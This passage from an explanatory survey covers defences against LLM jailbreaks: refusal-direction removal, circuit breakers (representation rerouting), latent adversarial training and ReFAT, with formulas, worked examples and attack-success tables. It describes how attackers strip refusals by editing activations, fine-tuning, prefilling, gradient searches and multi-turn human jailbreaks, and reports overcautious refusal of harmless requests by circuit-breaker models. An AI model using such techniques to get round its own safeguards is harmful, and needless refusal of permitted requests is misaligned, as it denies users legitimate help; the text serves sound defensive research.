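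However, adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. The researchers built a test of 200 requests on which each unedited model refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B, adding any of the directions raised refusals to at least 92% on both. The wording of the refusals varied. The direction derived from requests that treat the model as human produced replies stressing that it was not human, while others produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers.

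Most refusal rates in these results were close to 100%, which left little room for differences to appear. One exception was Qwen 7B, where adding the direction for incomplete questions left refusals at about half. Still, the overall pattern is consistent with a single control over whether a model refuses, with different directions affecting how it refuses. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) supports this on a smaller scale. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for two kinds of refusal were about 75° apart, and adding one changed the vocabulary of a refusal but not the decision to refuse.

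The directions differed more when they were removed. Joad and colleagues found that removing a direction computed from safety refusals nearly eliminated those refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30–50% of requests in the non-safety categories. Removing a direction computed from all 11 categories together worked much more widely. On a common pool of requests that each model had refused, it turned 87% of refusals into answers for Qwen, 70% for Llama 3 and 81% for Gemma 2.

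The safety direction reached only 13%, 14% and 2% on that pool. It worked well on safety refusals, so these low figures are hard to explain unless the pool contained few such refusals. The results for individual categories therefore call for some caution.

The mixture is still a single direction, so this result supports the practical claim of the 2024 paper but complicates the theory. Joad and colleagues explain this result using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. They found that different kinds of refusal shared a core of features, and each also had some of its own. A direction that captures the shared core can therefore disable most refusals without capturing the features specific to each kind.

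Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, reached a similar conclusion by measuring what safety training changes. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse a set of jailbreaks and compared its activations before and after. The training cut the model's average StrongREJECT score from 0.65 to 0.05. A few directions accounted for most of the change in activations. One largely determined refusal, while smaller ones responded to features such as role-play and hypothetical stories, and some of these strengthened the main direction. Llama 3.1 8B had already been through safety training, so the experiment shows what further training added and may not describe how the model first learned to refuse.

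An attacker can usually do well with one good direction, but a defender has a harder job because a model trained to withstand the removal of one direction may not withstand the removal of another.

### Defences and tools that followed

The discovery gave defenders a specific attack to train against. In refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT), for example, the developer removes the direction during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object in *INSEP* that such defences depend on the estimate of the direction used in training, since an attacker can compute a new estimate from different requests or at a different layer.

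Other people wrote open-source tools that automate the edit. Arditi and colleagues had estimated that editing a 70-billion-parameter model would cost less than $5 in computing. They argued that publishing the method would not substantially change the risk of releasing open weights, because attackers could already undo safeguards by fine-tuning.

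## Circuit breakers

Direction removal works because refusal training leaves a model's harmful knowledge in place and adds little more than a switch in front of it. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), published in June 2024, the same month as the refusal-direction paper, proposed a defence that does not depend on that switch. The defence is named after the device that cuts the power when an electrical circuit overloads. A model with circuit breakers may start on a harmful answer, but its internal computation should break down before the answer becomes useful.

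Zou and colleagues worked at the security company Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety. They observed that an attacker can reach the same harmful answer by many routes, such as a story, a rare language, a string of odd characters or a prefilled reply. Refusal training teaches the model to turn requests away at the start, and adversarial training guards against attacks the developer has already thought of. But the model must compute the harmful answer whichever route the attacker takes, and Zou and colleagues held that the activations behind the answer do not depend on the route. If so, a developer can disrupt those activations without foreseeing the attacks, and needs only a good range of harmful outputs. The researchers therefore called the method "attack-agnostic". Most of the later dispute about circuit breakers is about whether the activations do not in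 fact depend on the route.

### How representation rerouting works

Zou and colleagues tested a technique called representation rerouting (RR), which requires two datasets. The circuit breaker set contains short harmful requests and answers in many categories, which they generated with a language model that had no safeguards. They removed examples that closely resembled requests in HarmBench, the benchmark they planned to test on. The retain set contains text on which the model's behaviour should not change, including ordinary instructional conversations and XSTest, a dataset designed to expose needless refusals.

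The circuit breaker set is harder to build for a model that already refuses well. When Llama 3 reads a harmful request, its activations may reflect refusing more than answering, which would leave the training nothing harmful to disrupt. Zou and colleagues addressed this by including harmful answers with the requests deleted. They also added examples of refusals to the retain set to preserve the model's normal way of refusing. With both changes, the average success rate across six attacks was 2.5%. Without the first change, it was 5.8%. Without the second, it was 0.6%, but the model became worse at ordinary tasks.

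The developer then makes two copies of the model, keeps one frozen as a reference, and trains the other through a small set of extra weights added to its earlier layers. At each training step, each copy processes the same texts, some from each set, and the developer compares their activations at the 10th and 20th layers.

For harmful text, the comparison uses cosine similarity. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the frozen copy's activations and $\mathbf{h}'$ the trained copy's, then

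$$\cos(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{h}') = \frac{\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{h}'}{\|\mathbf{h}\| \, \|\mathbf{h}'\|}$$

where the top is the sum of the products of matching numbers and the bottom is the two lengths multiplied together. The result is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The rerouting loss is this number, with anything below zero counted as zero:

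$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\bigl(0, \; \cos(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{h}')\bigr)$$

Suppose the frozen copy's activations for a harmful sentence are (3, 4). Before training, the second copy's activations are the same. If training moves them to (4, 3), the dot product of the two vectors is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96.

| Trained copy's activations | Cosine similarity with (3, 4) | Rerouting loss |
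|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (40, −30) | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 |

Training reduces the loss by turning the activations until they are at right angles to their original direction. Negative values count as zero so that turning the activations past a right angle does not reduce the loss further, as the last row shows. The loss also ignores the activations' length, as the fourth row shows. In the real models, Zou and colleagues found that activations often became much longer once the circuit had broken, although they had not trained for this.

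An activation made up of several thousand numbers has an enormous number of directions at right angles to it, and the loss does not favour any of them. The later layers therefore receive activations unlike those they learned to handle, and the model usually writes gibberish. Zou and colleagues suggested that a developer could instead steer the activations towards a refusal or the signal that ends a reply, but left this for later work. They did try pushing the activations towards random directions. On Llama 3, two versions of this failed to train, and a third had an average attack success rate of 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine version.

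For text from the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two copies' activations, $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{g}'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \|\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{g}'\|$$

This loss penalises any change in the direction or length of the model's representation of a harmless sentence. If the frozen copy's representation is (1, 2) and the trained copy's is (1.5, 2), the loss is 0.5.

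The two losses pull against each other, because a change that scrambles harmful activations is likely to disturb harmless ones too. Zou and colleagues combined them with weights that shift during training. At step $t$ of $T$,

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant, 10 for Llama 3. At the start the rerouting loss has a weight of 10 and the retain loss a weight of 0. Halfway through, the weights are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the end both are 5. Early training therefore concentrates on breaking the harmful activations, and later training increasingly protects the harmless ones. With the numbers above, the halfway total is 7.5 × 0.96 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 8.45. The whole process took 150 steps and about 20 minutes on one data-centre graphics chip, so it is far cheaper than adversarial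 training.

To test whether the training had the intended effect on Llama 3's activations, Zou and colleagues started the model's reply with the opening words of a drug recipe. From layer 10 onwards, the cosine similarity between the original and trained models' activations dropped sharply while the model was still processing those words. Little changed at layer 5, where the training had not targeted the activations. When the researchers disguised one word of the opening for Mistral 7B, the circuit breaker took effect later, and the model began writing harmful text before lapsing into nonsense.

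### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested RR on requests from HarmBench, using a classifier to judge the replies and checking its verdicts manually. For Llama 3 8B, the average attack success rate across ten conditions (nine attacks and the plain requests with no attack) fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The table gives results for the plain requests and five of the attacks.

| Attack on Llama 3 8B | What the attacker needs | Original model | With RR |
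|---|---|---|---|
| None | Prompts | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request | Prompts and replies | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG, a gradient search for text to add to the request | Weights | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prefilling the start of the reply | Control of the reply | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding-space attack | Weights | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Steering the activations along a harmfulness direction | Weights | 91.2% | 8.7% |

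The model lost very little ability. Its score on MT-Bench, which rates a model's conversation out of 10, fell from 8.05 to 8.00, and its average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 68.8% to 68.3%. Results for Mistral 7B were similar, and the average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. GCG succeeded slightly less often against an existing version of Mistral that had been adversarially trained against it than against the RR version (7.8% versus 11.2%). But the adversarially trained version had a higher average attack success rate (31.7% versus 9.8%) and a lower MT-Bench score (6.00 versus 7.53). This comparison supports the argument that training against one attack gives patchy protection and greatly reduces ability.

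The researchers also combined circuit breakers with other methods of controlling activations to make Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 8B that Gray Swan did not release as open weights. The attack success rate on Cygnet was zero in nine of the ten conditions and 7.9% under the embedding-space attack. The average success rate was 38.1% for the original Llama 3 and 0.8% for Cygnet. Zou and colleagues described this reduction as roughly two orders of magnitude, although it is a factor of about 48. Cygnet also scored higher than the original Llama 3 on both measures of ability.

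The researchers extended RR to a model that reads images as well as text. An attack that altered the image within a fixed limit succeeded 91.0% of the time on the original model and 14.3% with RR. They also gave Llama 3 access to software tools, made 100 harmful requests and forced the model to begin by calling a tool. It complied with 82% of the requests before RR and 14% after.

Several features of these tests made the results look better than they would against a determined attacker. None of the attacks was designed to defeat rerouting. Zou and colleagues chose their training settings using a fixed set of attack prompts, and limited their claims to single-turn conversations. RR may not need training on specific attacks, but it does need training examples close to the harm it is meant to prevent. When Zou and colleagues trained separate models on each of six categories of harm, each model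 resisted its own category well, but a narrow category such as cybercrime gave less protection elsewhere than a broad one such as illegal activities.

Two of the results also match warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed in 2018 for defences that hide their gradients. The first sign is that an unlimited attack fails. The embedding-space attack placed no limit on how far the input could move, yet it failed on about a fifth of requests even against the undefended Llama 3, which suggests the attack was weak. The second sign is that an attacker without the weights does better than one with them. On the undefended model, GCG, which uses the weights, succeeded 44.5% of the time, and PAIR, which doesn't, succeeded 18.7% of the time. After RR, GCG's success rate was 2.5% and PAIR's was 7.5%. Gradient attacks on text are unreliable even against undefended models, so this reversal is only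 a hint that RR made the gradients less useful without necessarily making harmful answers much harder to reach.

### The embedding-space retest

In July 2024, Schwinn and Geisler repeated the embedding-space attack on the models that Zou and colleagues had released, making three simple changes to it. The attack success rate rose to 100%, although they had not tuned their version to the defence.

They found, among other weaknesses, that the original attack depended heavily on its step size. An attack that changes the input in steps of the wrong size can fail to make progress even against a weak defence.

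The result is also relevant to the claim that RR is "attack-agnostic". Both training sets consist of ordinary text, so RR trains the model to disrupt the activations that harmful text produces. Like refusal training, it does not prepare the model for inputs that match no words, so the later layers can still produce a fluent harmful answer. This explanation is inferred from the training method, since Schwinn and Geisler measured only whether the attack succeeded.

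Defenders of circuit breakers can fairly reply that a competent embedding-space attack also succeeds 100% of the time against undefended models and, as far as anyone has shown, against models with other defences. A test that gives every model the same score can't show that RR is worse than other defences, or that it gives no protection against weaker attacks. Zou and colleagues had themselves called the attack unrealistically strong for language models, which is reasonable for a hosted model that accepts only text.

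The attack is realistic for open-weight models, so the retest shows that RR does not stop someone who holds the weights and is willing to run an optimisation, but it does not rank defences. Ranking them in embedding space would require a limit on the attacker, such as a cap on how far the input may move or on the computation used, as image researchers have applied for years.

### Refusals of harmless requests

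Zou and colleagues had reported a small rise in needless refusals. On 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, Llama 3 refused 2.2% before RR and 6.2% after. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model, refused 20.6%.

Days after Gray Swan released the models, Confirm Labs tested them on OR-Bench and found that refusals rose from 4% to 38.5%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page describes the benchmark as a set of harmless but sensitive requests that models tend to refuse wrongly. Confirm Labs also repeated the WildChat test on 200 requests and got figures close to the original ones. The RR model was only a little more cautious than Llama 3 in everyday conversation, but it refused far more often on harmless requests that touch on a dangerous subject, where it also refused more often than Claude 3 Opus.

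Confirm Labs thought the RR model had become more sensitive to particular words. It refused a request that included the phrase "without breaking the law" from someone seeking help getting Covid treatment. It also refused to respond to someone who said their neighbour was a drug dealer, where the original Llama 3 expressed concern. Another researcher objected that this could not be the whole explanation, because the model correctly refused a question about putting one's boss to sleep forever, which contains no alarming word, and refused harmful requests in French.

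One commenter thought a model could reasonably refuse an OR-Bench request for help installing Python "without unauthorized access", since few innocent people would phrase it that way. On this view, part of the 38.5% refusal rate is justified. Confirm Labs replied that a developer chooses separately where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests and how hard to make it for an attacker to cross. Any detector catches more harmful requests if it flags more requests overall. Some of the fall in attack success may therefore come from moving the line, which a developer could have done by simpler means.

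One of the original experiments partly addresses this objection. Zou and colleagues compared RR with a probe, a small separate classifier that reads the model's activations as it writes and stops the reply if they look harmful. They set the probe's threshold so that it refused about as many WildChat requests as RR did. On Llama 3, the average attack success rate across five conditions was 32.6% for the original model, 9.0% with the simplest probe, 6.8% with a better one and 3.1% with RR. But RR refuses few WildChat requests, and the comparison might look different if they had matched refusal rates on OR-Bench.

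The attacks in that experiment targeted only the model, and a serious attacker would try to fool the probe as well. One critic suspected that RR is a similar detector trained into the model's own layers, and that its scrambled activations mainly make gradient attacks harder to optimize. If so, an attacker who worked out what the detector responds to could target it directly. RR still has one practical advantage over a probe for open-weight models, because the rerouting is part of the weights and takes some effort to undo.

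Refusals are also harder to count when a model produces gibberish, because gibberish contains none of the refusal phrases that Stanford AIMS Lab looks for when scoring. Zou and colleagues looked for such phrases too, but they also checked how improbable each reply's text was, so that nonsense counted as a refusal.

### The human testers

All these tests used automated attacks or fixed collections of requests. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, used human testers instead. The testers had less access than most of the automated attacks in the original paper. They typed into a chat window and couldn't see inside the model or prefill its replies, but they could hold a conversation of any length and choose among three levels of randomness in the replies.

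The testers were experienced, and most had tested at least three leading models before those models were released. Each had up to 30 minutes to work on one of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. If the first tester got only part of an answer, a second started again without seeing the earlier attempt. A reviewer checked each claimed success, and if the reviewer rejected it, a third tester tried and another reviewer judged the result. An approved success counted only if GPT-4o also classified it as one. This made the human figures conservative, because GPT-4o rejected 11.6% of the RR successes that reviewers had approved.

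For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks on the three defended models whose weights they had, and counted a request as answered if any attack worked. All the defences used Llama 3 8B.

| Defence | Any of six automated attacks | Human testers | Average time for a human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| Latent adversarial training, which perturbs activations during training | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
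| DERTA, which trains a model to refuse even partway through an answer | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 minutes |
| Cygnet | 0% in the original paper | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes |

Human attackers succeeded against RR about six times as often as all the automated attacks combined, even though two of those attacks used the model's weights. Cygnet, a closely related defence, had done better than RR in every automated test but did worse than RR against people, so the automated scores did not predict which defence was stronger.

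Li and colleagues took Cygnet's automated scores from the original paper, and the company may have used a different system prompt, so comparing those scores with the testers' results needs some care. The testers used Cygnet's API, which let a conversation continue after the circuit breaker tripped, whereas the public chat page ended it. The 70.4% figure counts only the 169 of 240 requests that succeeded before the breaker tripped. Including the 17 that succeeded afterwards would raise it to 77.5%.

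More than nine in ten of the successful HarmBench conversations took more than one turn. Developers had usually trained and tested their defences on single exchanges, as Zou and colleagues did. A long conversation can approach a harmful answer through steps that each look harmless, and the activations at each step may not resemble those in the circuit breaker set. But the human testers could also change the level of randomness and drew on professional experience, so the study doesn't show how much of the gap between people and programs comes from conversation length. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the human and automated results too closely, and they suggest an experiment limiting people to a single turn.

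The testers' comments on RR fit Confirm Labs' explanation. One said the model turned to gibberish only at certain terms, so the same idea in different words often got through. Several disliked that a single gibberish reply ruined the rest of a conversation and forced them to start again. One called it a zero-tolerance system that would annoy people with legitimate questions. Another said the model wasn't usually very difficult to beat, and that producing nonsense at certain words was a kind of cheating.

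The study did not have its human testers attack an undefended Llama 3, so we don't know how much RR reduced their success. RR was the hardest of the four defences to break, by nearly 19 percentage points, which suggests that it had some effect. The testers still broke it on more than half the requests within the time allowed, and someone with a single harmful aim could spend days trying.

### Is a higher attack cost a gain?

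In 2025, Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers with attacks written in ordinary text. This rules out the easiest argument for RR, that only an attacker with unrealistic access could fully defeat it.

Nasr and colleagues class circuit breakers among the defences that train a model on known attacks, but the training data Zou and colleagues described contained harmful requests and answers, with no library of jailbreaks. The criticism still fits because RR learns from a fixed set of examples, without the repeated search for new weaknesses that made adversarial training durable for image classifiers.

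Defenders of the method say that a 100% success rate doesn't measure how hard the attacker had to work. Their argument began with two attacks that Confirm Labs tried in 2024. One was a version of GCG that searched for text that would make the model begin its reply in a particular way. The usual openings failed, but the fourth one they tried worked. For the other attack, Confirm Labs trained a copy of the model to be more harmful and used the copy's activations to guide the search for a prompt. That prompt then worked on the original RR model without any change to the model's internals.

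Confirm Labs called RR's weakness to GCG moderate. A commenter objected that Confirm Labs had chosen the opening by hand for one request and tested it on that same request, which shows little about other requests. The commenter thought it would be a very strong result if RR forced an attacker to pick a new opening for each request and run GCG four times as often, and the attacker still succeeded only some of the time. Confirm Labs answered that a single example is enough to expose a weakness in a security method, because the method's worst case matters more than its average. They also thought circuit breakers generalised better than most defences they had seen, and called the paper a major step forward.

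The evidence on attack effort is limited and mixed. GCG became much less effective, and testers at Scale AI said they had to work more slowly and carefully against RR. But their successful attacks took under 14 minutes on average, and according to another commenter, one person had broken Cygnet in three hours. Even if extra effort counts in a defence's favour, it protects an open-weight model only when every attack available to someone with the weights requires it.

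The original tests of circuit breakers do not show whether the defence survives fine-tuning. All nine attacks changed the model's input or adjusted its activations while it ran, and none retrained it. When a commenter asked why Confirm Labs had built such elaborate prompts, they agreed that fine-tuning is enough for anyone who only wants harmful output from an open-weight model. A person who can fine-tune has no reason to take on the extra work that circuit breakers add to prompt attacks.

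## Latent and refusal-feature adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies adversarial training to a model's internal activations, or "latents". The developer repeatedly looks for the change to these activations that does most to make the model misbehave, then trains the model to behave well despite that change. Circuit breakers do not include this repeated search for new weaknesses. Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT) replaces the search with a single change already known to be damaging, the removal of the refusal direction.

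### Searching for the worst change to the activations

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, treat a model as two parts. The early layers $f_\theta$ turn a request $x_i$ into activations, and the later layers $g_\theta$ turn those activations into a reply. If $y_i$ is the reply the developer wants, the objective is

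$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \; L\bigl(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i), \, y_i\bigr)$$

The inner part searches for the change $\delta_i$ that raises the loss most, with its length capped at $\epsilon$. The outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to keep the loss low despite that change. Mądry and colleagues used the same objective for images, but here the change is made to the activations. Gradients work well here because activations, unlike words, can shift by any small amount. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses LAT as a baseline, with only 16 steps in each inner search.

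Developers train against altered activations because there are far too many possible inputs to search. Many differently worded jailbreaks may have similar effects inside the model, so one change to the activations could stand in for attacks that the developer has never seen. The search also extends to activations that no text could produce, which can waste training. Casper and colleagues limited that waste by keeping each altered value within the range they saw in unaltered activations.

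The earlier simplified two-number model of the refusal direction illustrates the cap's effect. Harmful request A extended 7.6 units along that direction, and the model refused anything above 5. The most damaging change of a given length pushes the activations straight back along the refusal direction.

| Change to request A's activations | Length of change | Amount left along the direction | Model refuses above 5 | Model refuses above 4 |
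|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.6 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Worst change with a cap of 2 | 2 | 5.6 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Worst change with a cap of 3 | 3 | 4.6 | Answers | Refuses |
| Direction removal | 7.6 | 0 | Answers | Answers |

With a cap of 2, the search finds no failure, so the model learns nothing. With a cap of 3, the developer can fix the failure by lowering the threshold to 4, and the model still answers the two harmless requests, at 2.6 and 3.0. A cap of 5 would bring request A down to 2.6, and the model could not refuse it without also refusing both harmless requests. Direction removal is a larger change than any of these, so the training never prepares the model for it. A real model has thousands of other dimensions, and the developer hopes it will learn to detect harm from some of those instead.

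Casper and colleagues tried LAT on an image classifier, a text classifier and Llama 2 7B. They planted backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) in each one. Then they trained each model on clean data in three ways: with LAT, with adversarial training on the input, and with random changes to the activations.

LAT did best on images, where it improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under unfamiliar attacks 68% more than adversarial training did. On the text classifier the advantage was only about 1%. On Llama 2, LAT matched or beat adversarial training at making the model forget undesirable text, but results for the backdoors depended on the dataset, and adversarial training did better on one of the two. In some runs, all three kinds of training made a backdoor more entrenched. Casper and colleagues also found LAT less predictable than adversarial training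 and more work to configure, because results depended on which layer they disturbed, and because the size of the cap had no clear meaning.

The original paper on latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbed activations to prepare the model for unforeseen inputs. It did not test jailbreaks, and it stated that the method was not meant to stop attackers who can access the activations, the attackers who matter most for open-weight models.

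### Steering the search towards harmful answers

The search in that version is untargeted, so it only pushes the model away from the reply the developer wants. The model can depart from a refusal by writing nonsense rather than a harmful answer. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a targeted version, which looks for changes that make the model give a particular harmful answer.

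Each training example contains a harmful request, a harmful answer $\tilde{y}$ and a refusal $y$. Let $P$ be the probability that the model gives a reply while the change is in place. The search tries to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(\tilde{y}) - \log\bigl(1 - P(y)\bigr)$$

and the developer then adjusts the weights to minimise the same expression with the two replies swapped:

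$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}} = -\log P(y) - \log\bigl(1 - P(\tilde{y})\bigr)$$

Some invented probabilities show why the search matters. They treat each reply as a single choice, though real replies run to many tokens.

| | Probability of refusal | Probability of harmful answer | Search loss | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the activations | 0.90 | 0.02 | 6.21 | 0.13 |
| Worst change found | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 3.22 |

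Ordinary refusal training uses only the first row, where the loss is almost zero. The weights therefore barely move, even though a moderate perturbation to the model's activations would produce a harmful answer. LAT trains on the second row, where there is a lot to correct.

A third loss, computed on harmless conversations without perturbing the activations, is meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. For Llama 3 8B, Sheshadri and colleagues used it to keep the model's predictions close to the original model's. For the other two losses, they perturbed activations at four layers spread through the network, only at the token positions of the user's request, and capped the perturbation separately at each layer.

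In their jailbreak experiment, they trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The method they label LAT combines refusal training, adversarial training on the embeddings, and latent adversarial training itself. On Llama 2, they compared it with refusal training alone, refusal training plus embedding-space adversarial training, and R2D2, which runs the GCG attack during training and teaches the model to refuse the resulting prompts.

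The six attacks were plain harmful requests, PAIR, prefilling, GCG, AutoPrompt (another gradient-based text search), and GCG combined with a many-shot attack, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. The StrongREJECT judge determined which attacks succeeded. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Attack or test | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal, embedding-space and latent training |
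|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Combining LAT with embedding-space training beat refusal training under every attack that left room for improvement, and lowered the MMLU score by about 2.5 points. This result does not isolate the effect of LAT, because no Llama 3 model had embedding-space training alone. On Llama 2, embedding-space training alone cut attack success from as much as 27.7% for the original model to between 0% and 4.3%, which left little for LAT to improve.

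The saving in computation is easier to believe. On Llama 2, Sheshadri and colleagues' combined method took 9 times as many passes through the model as refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. They estimated that R2D2 used about 36 times as many GPU hours as the combined method. The combined method also did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one of the reported measures, although its MT-Bench score (0.586, on a scale up to 1) was lower than the original model's 0.633.

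The untargeted search was about as good as the targeted one, or slightly worse, against most attacks on Llama 3, but much worse against prefilling and GCG. However, it reduced the model's general ability less.

The measured attack success rate depended heavily on the judge. Under PAIR, the rate for the original Llama 3 was 8.9% with StrongREJECT and 54.0% with HarmBench's classifier. Sheshadri and colleagues found the same ranking of defences with both judges, but after reading replies they estimated that in some cases most of the successes StrongREJECT recorded were false alarms.

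In a separate experiment that bears more directly on unforeseen failures, Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove backdoors from five models that another team had trained to become harmful whenever a request contained a secret phrase. They did not know the phrases and used general examples of harmful text. Another model scored the safety of each reply, with higher scores being safer. For one backdoored model, replies to requests with the phrase averaged −6.95 at first, −1.27 after ordinary training on preferred replies, and 2.78 when the researchers added LAT. LAT improved on ordinary training for all five models, and reduced MMLU scores by about a percentage point or less. It therefore reduced harmful behaviour that no training example had triggered, though the researchers knew roughly what sort of behaviour to look for.

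The jailbreak tests are less informative about open weights because all six attacks work through the text the model reads, including any prefilled reply, and none edits the activations or weights. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to break the Llama 3 model by hand. They found it relatively difficult but did find wordings that worked, including one framed as a school history question. Human testers at Scale AI later got harmful answers from a LAT model on about three-quarters of requests.

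### Replacing the search with direction removal

ReFAT came out of a study of how jailbreaks work. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) ran four kinds of attack on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and measured how each successful attack moved the activations of the original request. On average, all four kinds moved the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction, far more consistently than chance would explain.

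To test whether this shared movement causes the jailbreaks, Yu and colleagues reran the successful prompts and reset the activations' component along the refusal direction to its average for undisguised harmful requests. The attacks almost entirely stopped working. The models' MMLU and MT-Bench scores barely changed, so the reset had not simply broken the models. This is good evidence that these jailbreaks worked largely by suppressing the signal of harmfulness along that direction, though the test covered only attacks that had succeeded on models with ordinary refusal training.

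If jailbreaks remove the refusal direction, a developer can simulate them by removing it too. Yu and colleagues went further and argued that this removal approximates the worst possible change to the activations, which is what the inner search in LAT spends its time looking for. They scored each change by how far it moved the model from refusing towards complying, using the ratio

$$z = \frac{\log P(\text{refusal})}{\log P(\text{compliance})}$$

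and compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions of the same length. Directions computed from the last few layers ranked close to the most damaging of the 100.

That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because Llama 3 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and almost any two random directions in that space are nearly perpendicular. The cosine similarity between a random direction and the worst one would typically be about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$, and the best of 99 random tries would reach only about 0.04. If small changes have roughly proportional effects, a direction 84° away from the worst one (a cosine of 0.1) would do more damage than any of the 99. The ranking therefore shows that removing the refusal direction does much more damage than a random change, but not that it does nearly as much as a change found by a proper search. Wollschläger and colleagues later used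 a gradient search to find other effective directions.

The training itself is simple. The developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and removes the refusal direction from the activations of a random half of them. With $\mathbf{H}(x)$ as the activations and $\mathbf{R}$ as the refusal direction at each layer, the loss for harmful requests is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} = -\,p \log P\bigl(y \mid \mathbf{H}(x) - \mathbf{R}\bigr) - (1-p) \log P\bigl(y \mid \mathbf{H}(x)\bigr)$$

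where $p$, the chance of removal, is 0.5. A second loss trains the model to answer harmless requests as usual. Because training changes the model, the refusal direction moves too, so the developer recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. That takes a few extra runs through the model and no gradient search.

Yu and colleagues trained on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests from the circuit breakers data, plus 150 harmless requests that look harmful. They tested on 400 other harmful requests and averaged the verdicts of three judges. Their LAT figures come from the Llama 3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues released.

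| Llama 3 8B | Original | Refusal training | Embedding-space training | LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 10.4% | 4.9% | 7.4% | 3.3% | 7.6% |
| GCG | 27.1% | 28.3% | 11.8% | 9.1% | 13.3% |
| PAIR | 29.9% | 29.1% | 16.1% | 20.7% | 11.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 7.1% | 7.2% | 8.0% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| Direction removal | 53.3% | 50.8% | 36.5% | 45.0% | 10.4% |
| MMLU score | 65.9% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 65.2% |
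| Passes through the model per training step | – | 2 | 22 | 22 | 2.5 |

Direction removal was the strongest attack on the original model, and it worked almost as well on the LAT model. LAT trains a model to withstand the worst-case change up to a size limit, applied at four layers and only to the tokens of the user's request. Direction removal acts at every layer, and its change may exceed that limit. These differences probably explain why the attack still worked, though the size of the change was not measured in this comparison.

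ReFAT held up much better against direction removal, which succeeded on 21.1% of requests to Mistral 7B with ReFAT and 85.6% without it. For Gemma 7B, the rates were 18.8% and 92.8%. Against text attacks, LAT did better on GCG and plain requests, while ReFAT did better on PAIR. ReFAT also used about a ninth as many passes through the model as LAT. It caused almost no needless refusals on MMLU, where the three trained models refused between 0 and 6 of the 5,700 questions.

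ReFAT performs best against the attack it simulates, and both compute the refusal direction in the same way. An attacker who knew this could look for another direction, as Brugere and colleagues objected. ReFAT's fixed method takes less compute than a search because it doesn't look for other directions.

Yu and colleagues found that GCG could still break the ReFAT version of Llama 3, often by pushing it into another language or very informal English. The harmless requests used to compute the direction were standard English instructions, so the model refused harmful requests less reliably outside that style. Yu and colleagues recommended computing the direction from more varied requests.

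### What latent training does to the refusal direction

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) later studied how LAT changes the refusal direction itself. They found that disturbing the activations during training concentrated refusal in fewer dimensions, although they had expected it to spread refusal across more dimensions and so make it harder to remove.

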